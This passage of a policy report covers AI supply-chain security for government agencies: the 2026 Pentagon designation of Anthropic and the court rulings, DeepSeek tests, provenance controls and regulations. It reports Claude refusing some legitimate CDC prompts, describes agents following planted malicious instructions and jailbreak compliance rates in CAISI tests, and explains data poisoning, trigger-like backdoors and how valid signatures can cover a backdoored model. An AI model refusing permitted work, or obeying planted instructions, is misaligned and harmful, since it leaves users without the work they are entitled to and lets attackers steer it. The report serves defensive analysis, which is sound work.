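The drawback is that one firm's mistake can reach many systems, because Sequoia serves several NGA programmes as well as the Department of Defense. If the instructions led annotators to label mobile cranes as missile launchers, every model trained on those labels would learn the same error, even without an attack. If no second firm labelled the same pictures, there would be no conflicting labels to reveal the error. NGA also could not easily use the voting scheme that trains a separate model on each contractor's labels, because it has only one main contractor.

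Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* quotes a press release that lists that contractor's partners as BAE Systems, Vantor, Whiteboard Federal "and others". Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, also sells satellite imagery, so one company might both supply images and help label them. The announcements do not give each partner's role.

NGA could limit the risk with fairly little work by having its own analysts relabel a random sample. If 2 percent of the launcher labels were wrong, a sample of 200 would have about a 98 percent chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). Replacing the firm would be harder, because its annotators would take their experience with them. The decision on the option, due around 2028, would be a good time to find out whether another company could do the work.

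### How the Pentagon came to ban Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how that relationship broke down. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law was written without anticipating the surveillance AI makes possible.

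The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*; the dispute was over who decides how Claude may be used.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause for all the department's AI contracts. |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept. He threatens to label it a supply chain risk, or else to compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. |
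| 26 February | Anthropic refuses. |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announces the label and forbids military contractors to do any business with the company. |
| 3–4 March | Hegseth signs the formal determination, and Anthropic receives notice of it. |
| 9 March | Anthropic goes to court in California and in Washington, because the Pentagon has relied on two statutes. |
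| 26 March | The California court temporarily blocks the measures before it. |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the designation under the other statute. |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims. |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the other designation by two votes to one. |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case. |

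When the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) first blocked the measures in March, it noted that the government had never before applied this label to an American company.

### Two statutes and one disputed verb

The California case concerned section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which covers national security systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the chance that "an adversary" might sabotage such a system, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it, in order to spy on it or degrade it. The Washington case concerned section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on buying information technology. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out that section's definition, which uses "any person" instead of "an adversary" and the weaker "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". Under both statutes,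 the secretary must find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander must know in advance whether a system will work. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the D.C. Circuit found that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working.

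Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, made a similar argument after the California ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it, but objects to a vendor of critical software keeping control over how the military lawfully uses it.

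Anthropic replied that it could not do what the Pentagon feared, because it cannot see the department's prompts and cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery. The two prohibitions were contract terms that it had no technical way to enforce. It had told the Pentagon before the ban that it did not object to the use of Claude in the operation, and had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued at the appeal hearing that a government that distrusts a product can simply stop buying it.

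The two sides' technical claims conflict less than they seem to. A delivered model stays the same but becomes less useful as the world changes, so the department will want new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train each one. The D.C. Circuit relied on this point, saying that the Pentagon could not use systems "trapped in amber". The department and its contractors test every new version before approving it. The TrojAI results suggest that such testing could easily miss a well-hidden backdoor, but the same would be true of any other company's model. In California, the government conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model, and based its case on whether it could trust Anthropic.

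### What the courts decided

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found nothing in the record to suggest that Anthropic would sabotage its models. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated after the public announcements. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was also negotiating with the company, provided it instead. The record did not show that anyone had considered less intrusive measures.

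She also found that officials' conduct was inconsistent with their stated fear. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply the product he then called a danger. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Government agencies later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Lin concluded that the government had imposed the measures in retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had denied the company due process.

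The D.C. Circuit reached a different result under the broader statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main passages of the opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on regulating AI.

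Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and thought it required deliberate subversion and deceit. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

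Seventeen former officials, including national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, filed a brief on 20 October urging the full court to rehear the case. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) summarises their arguments. The officials call the security rationale a pretext because the Pentagon announced the penalty on social media before it had prepared any formal justification. They also point out that Congress sends challenges under this statute only to the D.C. Circuit, so the ruling governs every defence contractor in the country. The group describes itself as bipartisan, but its best-known members served Democratic presidents, and the brief is advocacy.

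The section 4713 designation remains in force. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. After the California decision, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

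### Whether a dispute over terms is a supply chain risk

Under the current rulings, the answer for section 3252 is no. Congress passed the section after a Senate committee warned of counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Pentagon's first instructions under the law referred to foreign intelligence, terrorists "or other hostile elements". The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that definition.

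Section 4713 is harder to interpret. The words "any person" support the majority, since Congress could have written "an adversary" again but did not. But the rest of the list supports Henderson, because a supplier would normally hide sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that Congress's statements about the law point to threats other than the one the court described.

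Each reading also has a practical drawback. Under the majority's reading, most leading AI companies could qualify as a risk, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Their protection would depend largely on the secretary's restraint. Under Henderson's reading, the Pentagon would have to deal with an open refusal through ordinary purchasing rules. It could stop buying Claude directly, but it told the California court that this would not keep Claude out of products sold by other contractors. Lin replied that existing rules already restrict some subcontracts with excluded firms, and that Michael had not raised the problem in his memo.

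The Pentagon was worried about a real form of dependence, whatever the statute covers. If a model refuses a task during an operation, the reason makes little difference to the commander. But a restriction written into a contract is the easiest kind to plan for, because the buyer can read it and arrange another tool for the prohibited task. A restriction that appears only in the model's behaviour is more dangerous. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem, but testing the model on the agency's real work before deployment could have revealed it sooner.

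The ban shows how dependence on a supplier can harm an agency when its own government cuts that supplier off. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used them. Three days after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services asked staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it did not already have a complete list. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude, so it evidently could not replace it quickly. If the benefits agency had built its document assistant on Claude, caseworkers could have lost the assistant because of a dispute about autonomous weapons.

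The effect may also spread further than the law requires. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said the designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. After the September ruling, lawyers suggested contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that does so gives up a supplier to avoid legal risk, whether or not the replacement is more secure.

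### What tests of DeepSeek can show

An agency may be unable to question the developer of a foreign model at all. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers a chat service and publishes the weights of its models. Using the service sends data to servers in China, which risks a leak. An agency that runs the weights on its own computers avoids that risk but still relies on training data it cannot inspect. Early in 2025, Taiwan barred its public agencies from using DeepSeek, and in February Australia banned the company's products from government devices. Several American agencies and states imposed their own restrictions.

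The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. It gave AI agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model followed those instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents running the leading American models. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the same model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models did.

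The first two results are evidence of weak safeguards, which could mean only that DeepSeek spent less on safety training. American models can have weak safeguards too. When the American company Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, all 50 succeeded, but so did 96 percent of its attacks on a large model from Meta. CAISI is not a neutral judge, because the White House had told it to look for Chinese propaganda in these models, and its parent department promotes American AI abroad. That is a reason for other laboratories to repeat the tests, though it does not make the numbers wrong.

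The third result is evidence of censorship or slanted training data. The censorship is probably deliberate, since Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", but it is a known policy aimed mainly at users in China. It would matter much more to an analyst who asked the model about Taiwan than to an engineer who used it to sort files.

A test by the security company CrowdStrike, published in November 2025, comes closest to finding something like a backdoor. Researchers asked R1 to write programs and added irrelevant details about the customer to some requests. Serious security flaws appeared in 19 percent of the programs written without such details, and in 27.2 percent when the customer was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet. A politically sensitive word therefore acted somewhat like a trigger, and the user would see only slightly worse code.

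CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had planted this behaviour. It suggested that training the model to follow the party line might have taught it to associate certain words with something bad, and that this association then affected unrelated work. The behaviour would then be a natural trojan, an accidental shortcut that resembles a planted one. The size of the effect supports this explanation, because a saboteur would want a trigger that worked far more often. However, an output test cannot establish intent, and clumsy sabotage could produce the same pattern.

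None of these three tests found deliberate tampering. The results still support keeping the tested models away from sensitive work, because an agent that obeys planted instructions is unsafe wherever its developer is based. The percentages describe models from 2025 and should not determine how an agency treats newer ones.

### Foreign engineers with permission to be there

Even if the government bans foreign models, an American model can run on systems that foreign staff help maintain. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The engineers could not access the systems directly, so they sent instructions to "digital escorts", American workers with security clearances, who entered the commands. Many escorts lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful.

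ProPublica did not report any theft or sabotage by the engineers. The arrangement was still a serious weakness, because it met a rule about who could access the system without achieving the rule's purpose. A harmful command would have reached the system through an authorised person and might not have looked unusual in the logs. Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using teams in China for this work, and Hegseth ordered a review. The speed of the change suggests that the department could have demanded it years earlier if the officials responsible had understood how the work was done.

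The benefits agency should ask its vendor who can administer the cloud as well as who built the model. A contract that specifies only where the data is stored would not cover an administrator who works from another country.

### Rules on leaving a supplier

The main US civilian rules on this kind of dependence are in memorandum M-25-22, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It tells agencies to write contracts that let them move their data and models to another supplier, and to ask for clear licensing terms, transparent prices and help with the handover. Vendors need an agency's explicit consent to train commercial AI on its non-public data. The memorandum excludes national security systems, so it would cover the document assistant but not the image recogniser.

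The value of a right to switch vendors depends on what the agency can take with it. The benefits agency can export its manuals, its logs and the few thousand sample answers it used for fine-tuning. It probably cannot take the fine-tuned model, because the weights are mostly the vendor's own work and sit in the vendor's cloud. It would have to fine-tune another company's model on the same answers and then check that the new assistant gave correct advice. It could do this in weeks if it had kept a good set of test questions, which it would need to tell whether the replacement was better or worse. Trying a second model once a year would show whether the contract's exit terms work in practice.

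Switzerland has tried to reduce dependence earlier in the supply chain. In September 2025 its two federal technical universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a publicly funded language model in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training software and the means to reconstruct the training data. A Swiss agency can therefore run the model itself and keep using a version for as long as it likes. It can also search the training data for a suspicious website or phrase, which buyers of closed commercial models cannot do.

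The tradeoff is that Apertus is less capable than the best commercial models, which may be acceptable for answering questions from a manual but not for harder work. The universities trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, much of it from the open web, so outsiders could have poisoned its data as they could any other developer's. The universities also used Nvidia chips, so Switzerland still depends on an American supplier for hardware.

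## Provenance controls: what hashes, signatures and component lists can prove

An agency that has chosen its suppliers well still has to check that it received what they sent and that nobody has changed it since. Cryptographic tools do this reliably and cheaply, but they are much less useful for judging whether the data was good in the first place.

### One batch of pictures, from collection to release

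Suppose an imagery company sends the intelligence agency 5,000 satellite pictures, and a contractor labels them for the image recogniser. The agency protects the batch as the NSA and its partners advise, and adds a quarantine step from the Australian-led guidance.

The company computes a hash of each picture as soon as the satellite has sent it down. If anyone alters even one pixel before the picture reaches the agency, the agency will compute a different hash and can reject the file. The company has to sign its list of hashes or send it by a separate route, since an attacker who can replace the pictures could replace an unprotected list too. The hash can't show that somebody doctored a picture before the company hashed it, or that an object in the picture is an inflatable decoy.

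Next, the annotator's software hashes the picture together with its label and signs the result with the annotator's private key, a number used to create signatures. Anyone can check the signature with a second, linked number, the public key. Whoever later revises the label has to sign the revision. An intruder who breaks into the contractor's network and relabels launchers as lorries cannot produce a valid signature without stealing a key. A bribed annotator can still sign false labels with their own key, but once the agency knows that the annotator was dishonest, it can use the signatures to find everything that person signed and have someone else relabel it.

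The agency then holds the batch on isolated computers while software scans it for malware and signs of poisoning, as NCSC-NZ's edition of the guidance recommends. Quarantine stops infected files and crude poisoning, such as hundreds of copies of one picture with the same wrong label. It would probably miss a few dozen plausible wrong labels. A backdoor might also appear only after the agency merges the batch with its own clean pictures, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

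Once the batch has passed, the agency records it in an append-only log, where staff can add records but cannot change old ones without detection. Each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so if someone edits an old record, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. An engineer who crops a picture adds the new version as a separate entry. The log prevents an insider from secretly changing a label, provided that several parties hold copies. Someone with the only copy could rebuild the whole chain. An insider can also still openly add a false record with a plausible excuse. The benefits agency may have to erase a claimant's file, which would be difficult if the file were in the log, so it could store the file elsewhere and log only the hash.

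Just before training, software checks that the stored data still matches its signatures. If the check fails, the NSA and its partners advise aborting the run and auditing the whole database. The check detects changes made to the data in storage, but not changes made afterward by malware on the training computers.

Finally, the agency signs the trained model so that its users can tell it from a substitute. This signature covers only the finished file. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an attacker who controls the training computers can produce a backdoored model with entirely valid records. An outsider can check ordinary software by compiling it again from its source code and comparing hashes. This check fails for a trained model because chips add numbers in a varying order, and the accumulated rounding errors give two runs on the same data slightly different weights. NCSC-NZ's edition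 still recommends such reproducible builds for models, and the advice suits the steps around training, such as cleaning data and packaging files. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking those steps by hash, so that the agency has to take only the training run on trust.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A hash or signature shows that data has not changed since someone hashed or signed it, but not that the data was true or clean at that moment. NCSC-NZ's edition also warns that verification does not cover changes made before publication.

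Hashes work best against split-view poisoning, because the picture that an attacker puts at a lapsed web address does not match the hash of the original. The bribed annotator's work would pass every cryptographic check in the pipeline, so a second person would have to look at the picture to catch it.

Live web pages have no fixed original to compare a copy against, since a news page may change several times a day for legitimate reasons. A company can hash pages after collecting them, but the hashes can only reveal later changes, not poison that was already there. The NSA and its partners suggest relying on consensus instead, for example by trusting a captioned picture only if it appears on many websites. This would make poisoning harder for an attacker who controls one lapsed domain. It would do little against the Pravda network, whose many sites mostly copy their material, unless the developer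 knew the sites were connected.

The agencies also advise organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data to avoid it until better ways of establishing trust exist. An agency that buys a commercial foundation model can't really follow this advice, because the vendor has already done the crawling.

Content credentials place a signed history inside a media file. Creators can attach information about themselves and their methods, and editing software can record later changes. The imagery company could use them to tell the agency which satellite took a picture and whether anyone had sharpened it. When honest suppliers need to edit pictures, credentials are more useful than a bare hash because they show the agency what changed. But according to the definition quoted in the NSA guidance, this metadata alone cannot establish whether content is "true". Most pictures on the open web carry no credentials,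 so their absence is poor evidence of forgery.

### Signed models and the files people run

Model signing extends the last step of the pipeline to outside suppliers. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, a signing system that many software developers already use. The developer logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that ties a key to that identity, and signs the file. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log.

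The OpenSSF Model Signing format is used to sign AI models by signing a list of hashes, one for each file in the model's folder. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), but customers have to set up the signature check themselves. Red Hat distributes a tool that runs this check before a model starts.

The signature should cover every file in the release. Arif and colleagues, who attacked settings files and wrappers, found that signing only some files, such as the weights, left the altered ones unprotected. Signing every file and checking the signature whenever the model runs would prevent the attack. The researchers say public model libraries rarely do this because developers treat templates and settings as things to edit.

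Many people run a quantised copy of a model rather than the version its developer signed. Quantising stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. A third party usually makes the copy, and the developer's signature does not cover it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offer quantised copies in the popular GGUF format. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and confirm an identical result, partly because the format has no field for the build settings. By comparison, more than 96 percent of packages in the Debian operating system pass the equivalent test.

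The missing information was often recoverable. In a trial on four repositories, researchers could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit version from the published details alone. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of the eight files they tried matched exactly on ordinary PC processors. An approximate match would be a poor substitute for an exact one, because harmless differences between computers could hide random changes to about 0.2 percent of the weights, and the researchers' statistical test did not detect a targeted edit.

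The maker of a copy could sign it, but the signature would prove only who made it, and a dishonest maker could sign a backdoored copy. The intelligence agency can simply download the signed original and quantise it on its own computers, but it would still inherit any backdoor already in the original.

### What a bill of materials contains

An AI bill of materials helps most after someone has discovered a problem. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of about five billion captioned images. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could automate the withdrawals, because no software linked the dataset to the models built from it. A complete set of bills of materials would have provided those links.

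The two main formats for component lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, began with software and have started to add fields for AI. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a free tool to generate CycloneDX bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool scored each bill out of 100.

| Group of fields | Examples | Average completeness |
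|---|---|---|
| Required fields | Format, version and serial number of the bill | 100 percent |
| Metadata | Supplier, main purpose, compliance with standards | 40 percent |
| Basic component data | Name, version, licence | 82 percent |
| Model card | Datasets, training settings, limitations, safety risks | 20 percent |
| External references | Research paper, source code, download address | 68 percent |

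The mean score was 54.31 out of 100. Only 39 percent of the bills named a dataset, 17 percent gave technical limitations and 0.22 percent had a meaningful description of the model. The mean is inflated by 20 points for required fields that the tool fills in itself. But it may also understate what publishers disclosed. The fields for intended use and ethical considerations were empty in all 97,940 bills, which suggests that the tool failed to extract them, and Erfan and colleagues accept that its limitations may have affected the results. The bills also reflect only what publishers put on public pages, and a vendor might give a paying customer more information.

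Even a completed dataset field in a component list may contain only a name, which stays the same if someone poisons the dataset. *TAIBOM* (2025) proposes signed, dated records that include the dataset's hash, and its comparison table describes SPDX and CycloneDX as lacking formal signing of datasets. The table also lists poisoning detection as a use of the system, which is an overstatement because a hash can reveal only poisoning that occurs after the hash is computed.

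### AI-made components and changes between versions

Provenance records become harder to keep when AI systems produce some of the components. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, made this one of the challenges in *AI Forge*, a June 2026 guide for university research teams in a programme it runs with the National Science Foundation and CAISI. According to the guide, AI agents now write code, create synthetic data and fine-tune other models, so an error in one component can spread to the next, as when flawed synthetic data corrupts a fine-tuning run.

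DARPA wants officials to have verifiable answers to four questions before they deploy a system: what is running, which parts a person wrote and which an AI wrote, what has changed since the last version, and how the change affects risk. Officials can answer the first with signatures and a registry of approved files. These are weaker evidence of authorship, because an engineer can sign a thousand model-generated labels without reading any of them. To show who or what wrote each item, the pipeline would have to record the model, its version and its instructions when the model generates it.

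DARPA proposes behavioural "diff testing" for changes between versions. Engineers give the old and new versions the same inputs and examine the cases where the outputs differ. If two versions of the recogniser agree on 9,880 of 10,000 pictures, analysts have 120 to look at. They learn far more from this than from comparing hashes, since retraining changes the hash even when behaviour stays the same.

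The method suits the document assistant particularly well because the vendor can replace the hosted model without sending the agency any file to check. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent in three months. Customers had no public list of changes and no way to return to the earlier version. The benefits agency could detect a change of that size by running a fixed set of benefit questions every night, but this would not detect a dormant backdoor.

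AI Forge is a research agenda and reports no results. It also calls for reproducible training pipelines, which may be its hardest goal because two training runs can differ so much.

### Signatures that have to last

The signatures in common use today rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, allowing it to forge them. The NSA and its partners therefore advise signing training data with quantum-resistant methods. They cite two US standards, ML-DSA, which relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and SLH-DSA, which relies on hashes.

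At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the type of structured lattice that ML-DSA uses. A panel of cryptographers assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For a fixed number of lattice components, the attack's running time grows as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each component. Cryptographers had expected much faster growth, so very large lattices of this type are less secure than they had thought. But ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and reaches higher security levels by adding components. Against even its smallest version, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which makes it much worse than known attacks.

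CIRG expects the attack to improve, but does not know whether the improvements will make the standard easier to break. It recommends using the highest security level each application can support, combining methods with different mathematical foundations, and building systems in which engineers can replace a method quickly.

On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards, and urged organisations to move to them faster. The NSA had made a similar appeal the day before. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises organisations already using the lattice standards to change nothing for now, because a rushed replacement could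 introduce mistakes. This is compatible with NIST's advice, which is mainly for organisations that have not yet switched.

The NSA's 2025 advice on signing data therefore still holds. Going back to older signatures would be a mistake, because a quantum computer could break them with far fewer resources. SLH-DSA is the more cautious choice for a training archive that may need to stay trustworthy for decades, since it does not rely on lattices. Its signatures are longer and take longer to create, but this hardly matters for a batch that the agency signs once. The agency could also sign with both SLH-DSA and a lattice-based method, so a forger would have to break both.

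Signatures are easier to protect against future attacks than encrypted messages, because a spy can record encrypted traffic and keep it until a better attack is available. An agency that sees a signature method weakening can sign its archive again with a stronger one. It has to do this while the old signatures are still reliable, or it will not know which records are genuine.

### When the vendor will not disclose its data

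These controls work best on data that the agency handles itself. Vendors of foundation models have reasons to keep their data private. Cesarano and Monperrus mention trade secrets, the risk of legal liability and licences that forbid disclosure. California and the European Union require developers to publish summaries of their data, but Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that outsiders can hardly verify such information from the model alone.

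A vendor could instead disclose references to its data. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) suggests listing dataset identifiers with cryptographic references, so that the data stays private. If the vendor handed over the hashes at the time of training, it could not later pass off a cleaner dataset to investigators as the original, but the agency would still not know what the dataset contained.

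The vendor could also answer membership queries, in which the agency names a document and the vendor says whether it is in the training data. An agency worried about the Pravda network could submit a list of the network's articles. This works only for material that someone already suspects, and an exact search might miss a lightly edited copy. The agency would also have to trust the vendor's answers.

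Third-party attestation reduces the need to trust the vendor. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that observes the training run, hashes the datasets and the finished model, and signs the resulting bill of materials. Anyone can check the signature with the platform's public key, which makes it much better evidence than a vendor's own certificate. However, Cesarano and Monperrus argue that users must then trust the platform, which an attacker could compromise instead. They also find that attestation based on secure hardware does not yet exist for the largest training runs. The approach is therefore more realistic for the contractor who fine-tunes the benefits agency's assistant than for the company that trained the underlying model.

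These options largely answer the objection about secrecy, because an agency can obtain evidence about a dataset without seeing it. They provide much weaker evidence that the data was clean. If a vendor's crawl had collected 250 poisoned documents, the hashes and the attestation would still be correct. Shen and colleagues add that checking whether disclosed data was used is easier than checking that nothing was left out, and an undisclosed source could be the poisoned one.

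The benefits agency should ask for records that it can use when something goes wrong. The vendor could deposit a signed list of hashes with a third party when it trains the model, and the contract could require the vendor to search its data whenever someone identifies a poisoned source. The agency could then find out within days whether its assistant was affected, without the vendor having to reveal its secrets.

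## Official rules and audits: what is required and what has been checked

A contract can require a vendor to keep and search records, but few official documents require agencies to ask for such terms. Most government publications on AI data security only give advice. The binding rules are new, and some are unfinished or cover only certain systems.

### Ten practices and a certificate

The NSA and its partners wrote their guidance for defence contractors, owners of national security systems, civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. They recommend ten practices:

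1. Use authoritative sources where possible, and record where data came from and what happened to it.
2. Check hashes to detect changes in storage or transit.
3. Sign the original data and every later revision.
4. Process data on infrastructure that checks every user and device, even those already inside the network.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and limit access accordingly.
6. Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing.
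7. Keep data on devices with certified cryptographic modules.
8. Use privacy techniques such as masking, differential privacy and federated learning, where the computing cost allows.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Repeat risk assessments as threats change.

Most of the ten practices protect data the agency already holds, and only the first deals directly with whether the data was reliable when it arrived. The benefits agency could follow all ten and still add a forged letter to its index, because it has to accept what claimants send.

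None of this is compulsory in itself, though some of it repeats duties that US federal agencies already have, such as using certified cryptographic modules and applying security controls from NIST's general catalogue. An inspector could therefore fault an agency more easily for leaving claimants' files unencrypted than for not knowing who wrote its fine-tuning examples.

For models that an agency buys, the guidance relies on the supplier's assurances. Developers should be able to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, and buyers should "strongly consider" requiring a formal certificate. People who compile datasets face a stricter standard. When they publish a dataset, they should certify, to the best of their ability, that it contains no malicious or inaccurate material. Nobody could honestly certify that for billions of web pages, and the same document later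 calls filtering such data for foundation models "a best-effort endeavor" and says that prescribing precise methods is impractical.

These passages are compatible only if the certificate describes what the supplier knows, not what the data contains. The guidance does not name a list of compromised sources that suppliers must check. A supplier that searches thoroughly and finds 40 suspicious pages will find the certificate harder to sign than one that never searched, so the certificate gives suppliers a reason not to look. In the United States, the False Claims Act offsets this a little because it covers suppliers who seek government payment in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. But a company that had followed normal industry practice would have a decent defence, since that practice is so loose.

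The guidance also says that suppliers should ideally describe their filtering methods and provide test results. This is a better idea, and an agency should make it the main requirement. A vendor could mix 1,000 known poisoned documents into a copy of its raw data, run its filters and report how many survive. If 50 survive, the filters let through 5 percent, and an attacker would have to get about 5,000 similar documents into the raw data for 250 to reach training. The result would apply only to the kinds of poison tested, but buyers could use it to compare vendors. The certificate should also give the date of the search, and the vendor should have to tell the agency if it finds poisoned data later.

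### Who must do what, and by when

| Rule | What it requires | Date | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Civilian agencies test high-impact AI and assess its data | April 2026 | Mainly the agency itself |
| US defence act for 2026, section 1512 | The Pentagon adopts an AI security policy and reviews its own practices | 16 June and 31 August 2026 | Congressional committees |
| Same act, section 1513 | The Pentagon writes a security framework and binds contractors to it | No deadline for the framework | Not settled |
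| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers manage data quality and guard against poisoning | August 2026 in the original Act; in 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 | Usually the supplier, then national authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers publish a summary of their training data | August 2025, or August 2027 for older models | European Commission |
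| UK code and ETSI standard | Developers record where public training data came from | Voluntary | Nobody, unless a contract provides for it |
| Chinese data standards | Developers screen sources, sample data and control labelling | November 2025 | The internet regulator, for public services |

The most important of these for an American benefits agency is M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025 together with its procurement memorandum. It gave civilian agencies a year to start testing "high-impact" AI before use, monitoring it afterwards and writing impact assessments that cover the quality of the data. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Benefit decisions clearly have such effects, but the agency could argue that its document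 assistant is not high-impact because it only helps caseworkers find the rules.

The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, but exempts some that only do preparatory work for a person's assessment. An auditor could test either argument by counting how often caseworkers act on the assistant's answer without opening the manual. If they nearly always do, it is hard to argue that the assistant only helps them decide.

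If the assistant counts as high-risk in the EU, its supplier must document where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it, and must take appropriate measures against data poisoning. The data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible", which is hardly firmer than the NSA's wording. For most such systems, the supplier assesses its own compliance before selling. The Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them, so the intelligence agency's image recogniser falls outside it.

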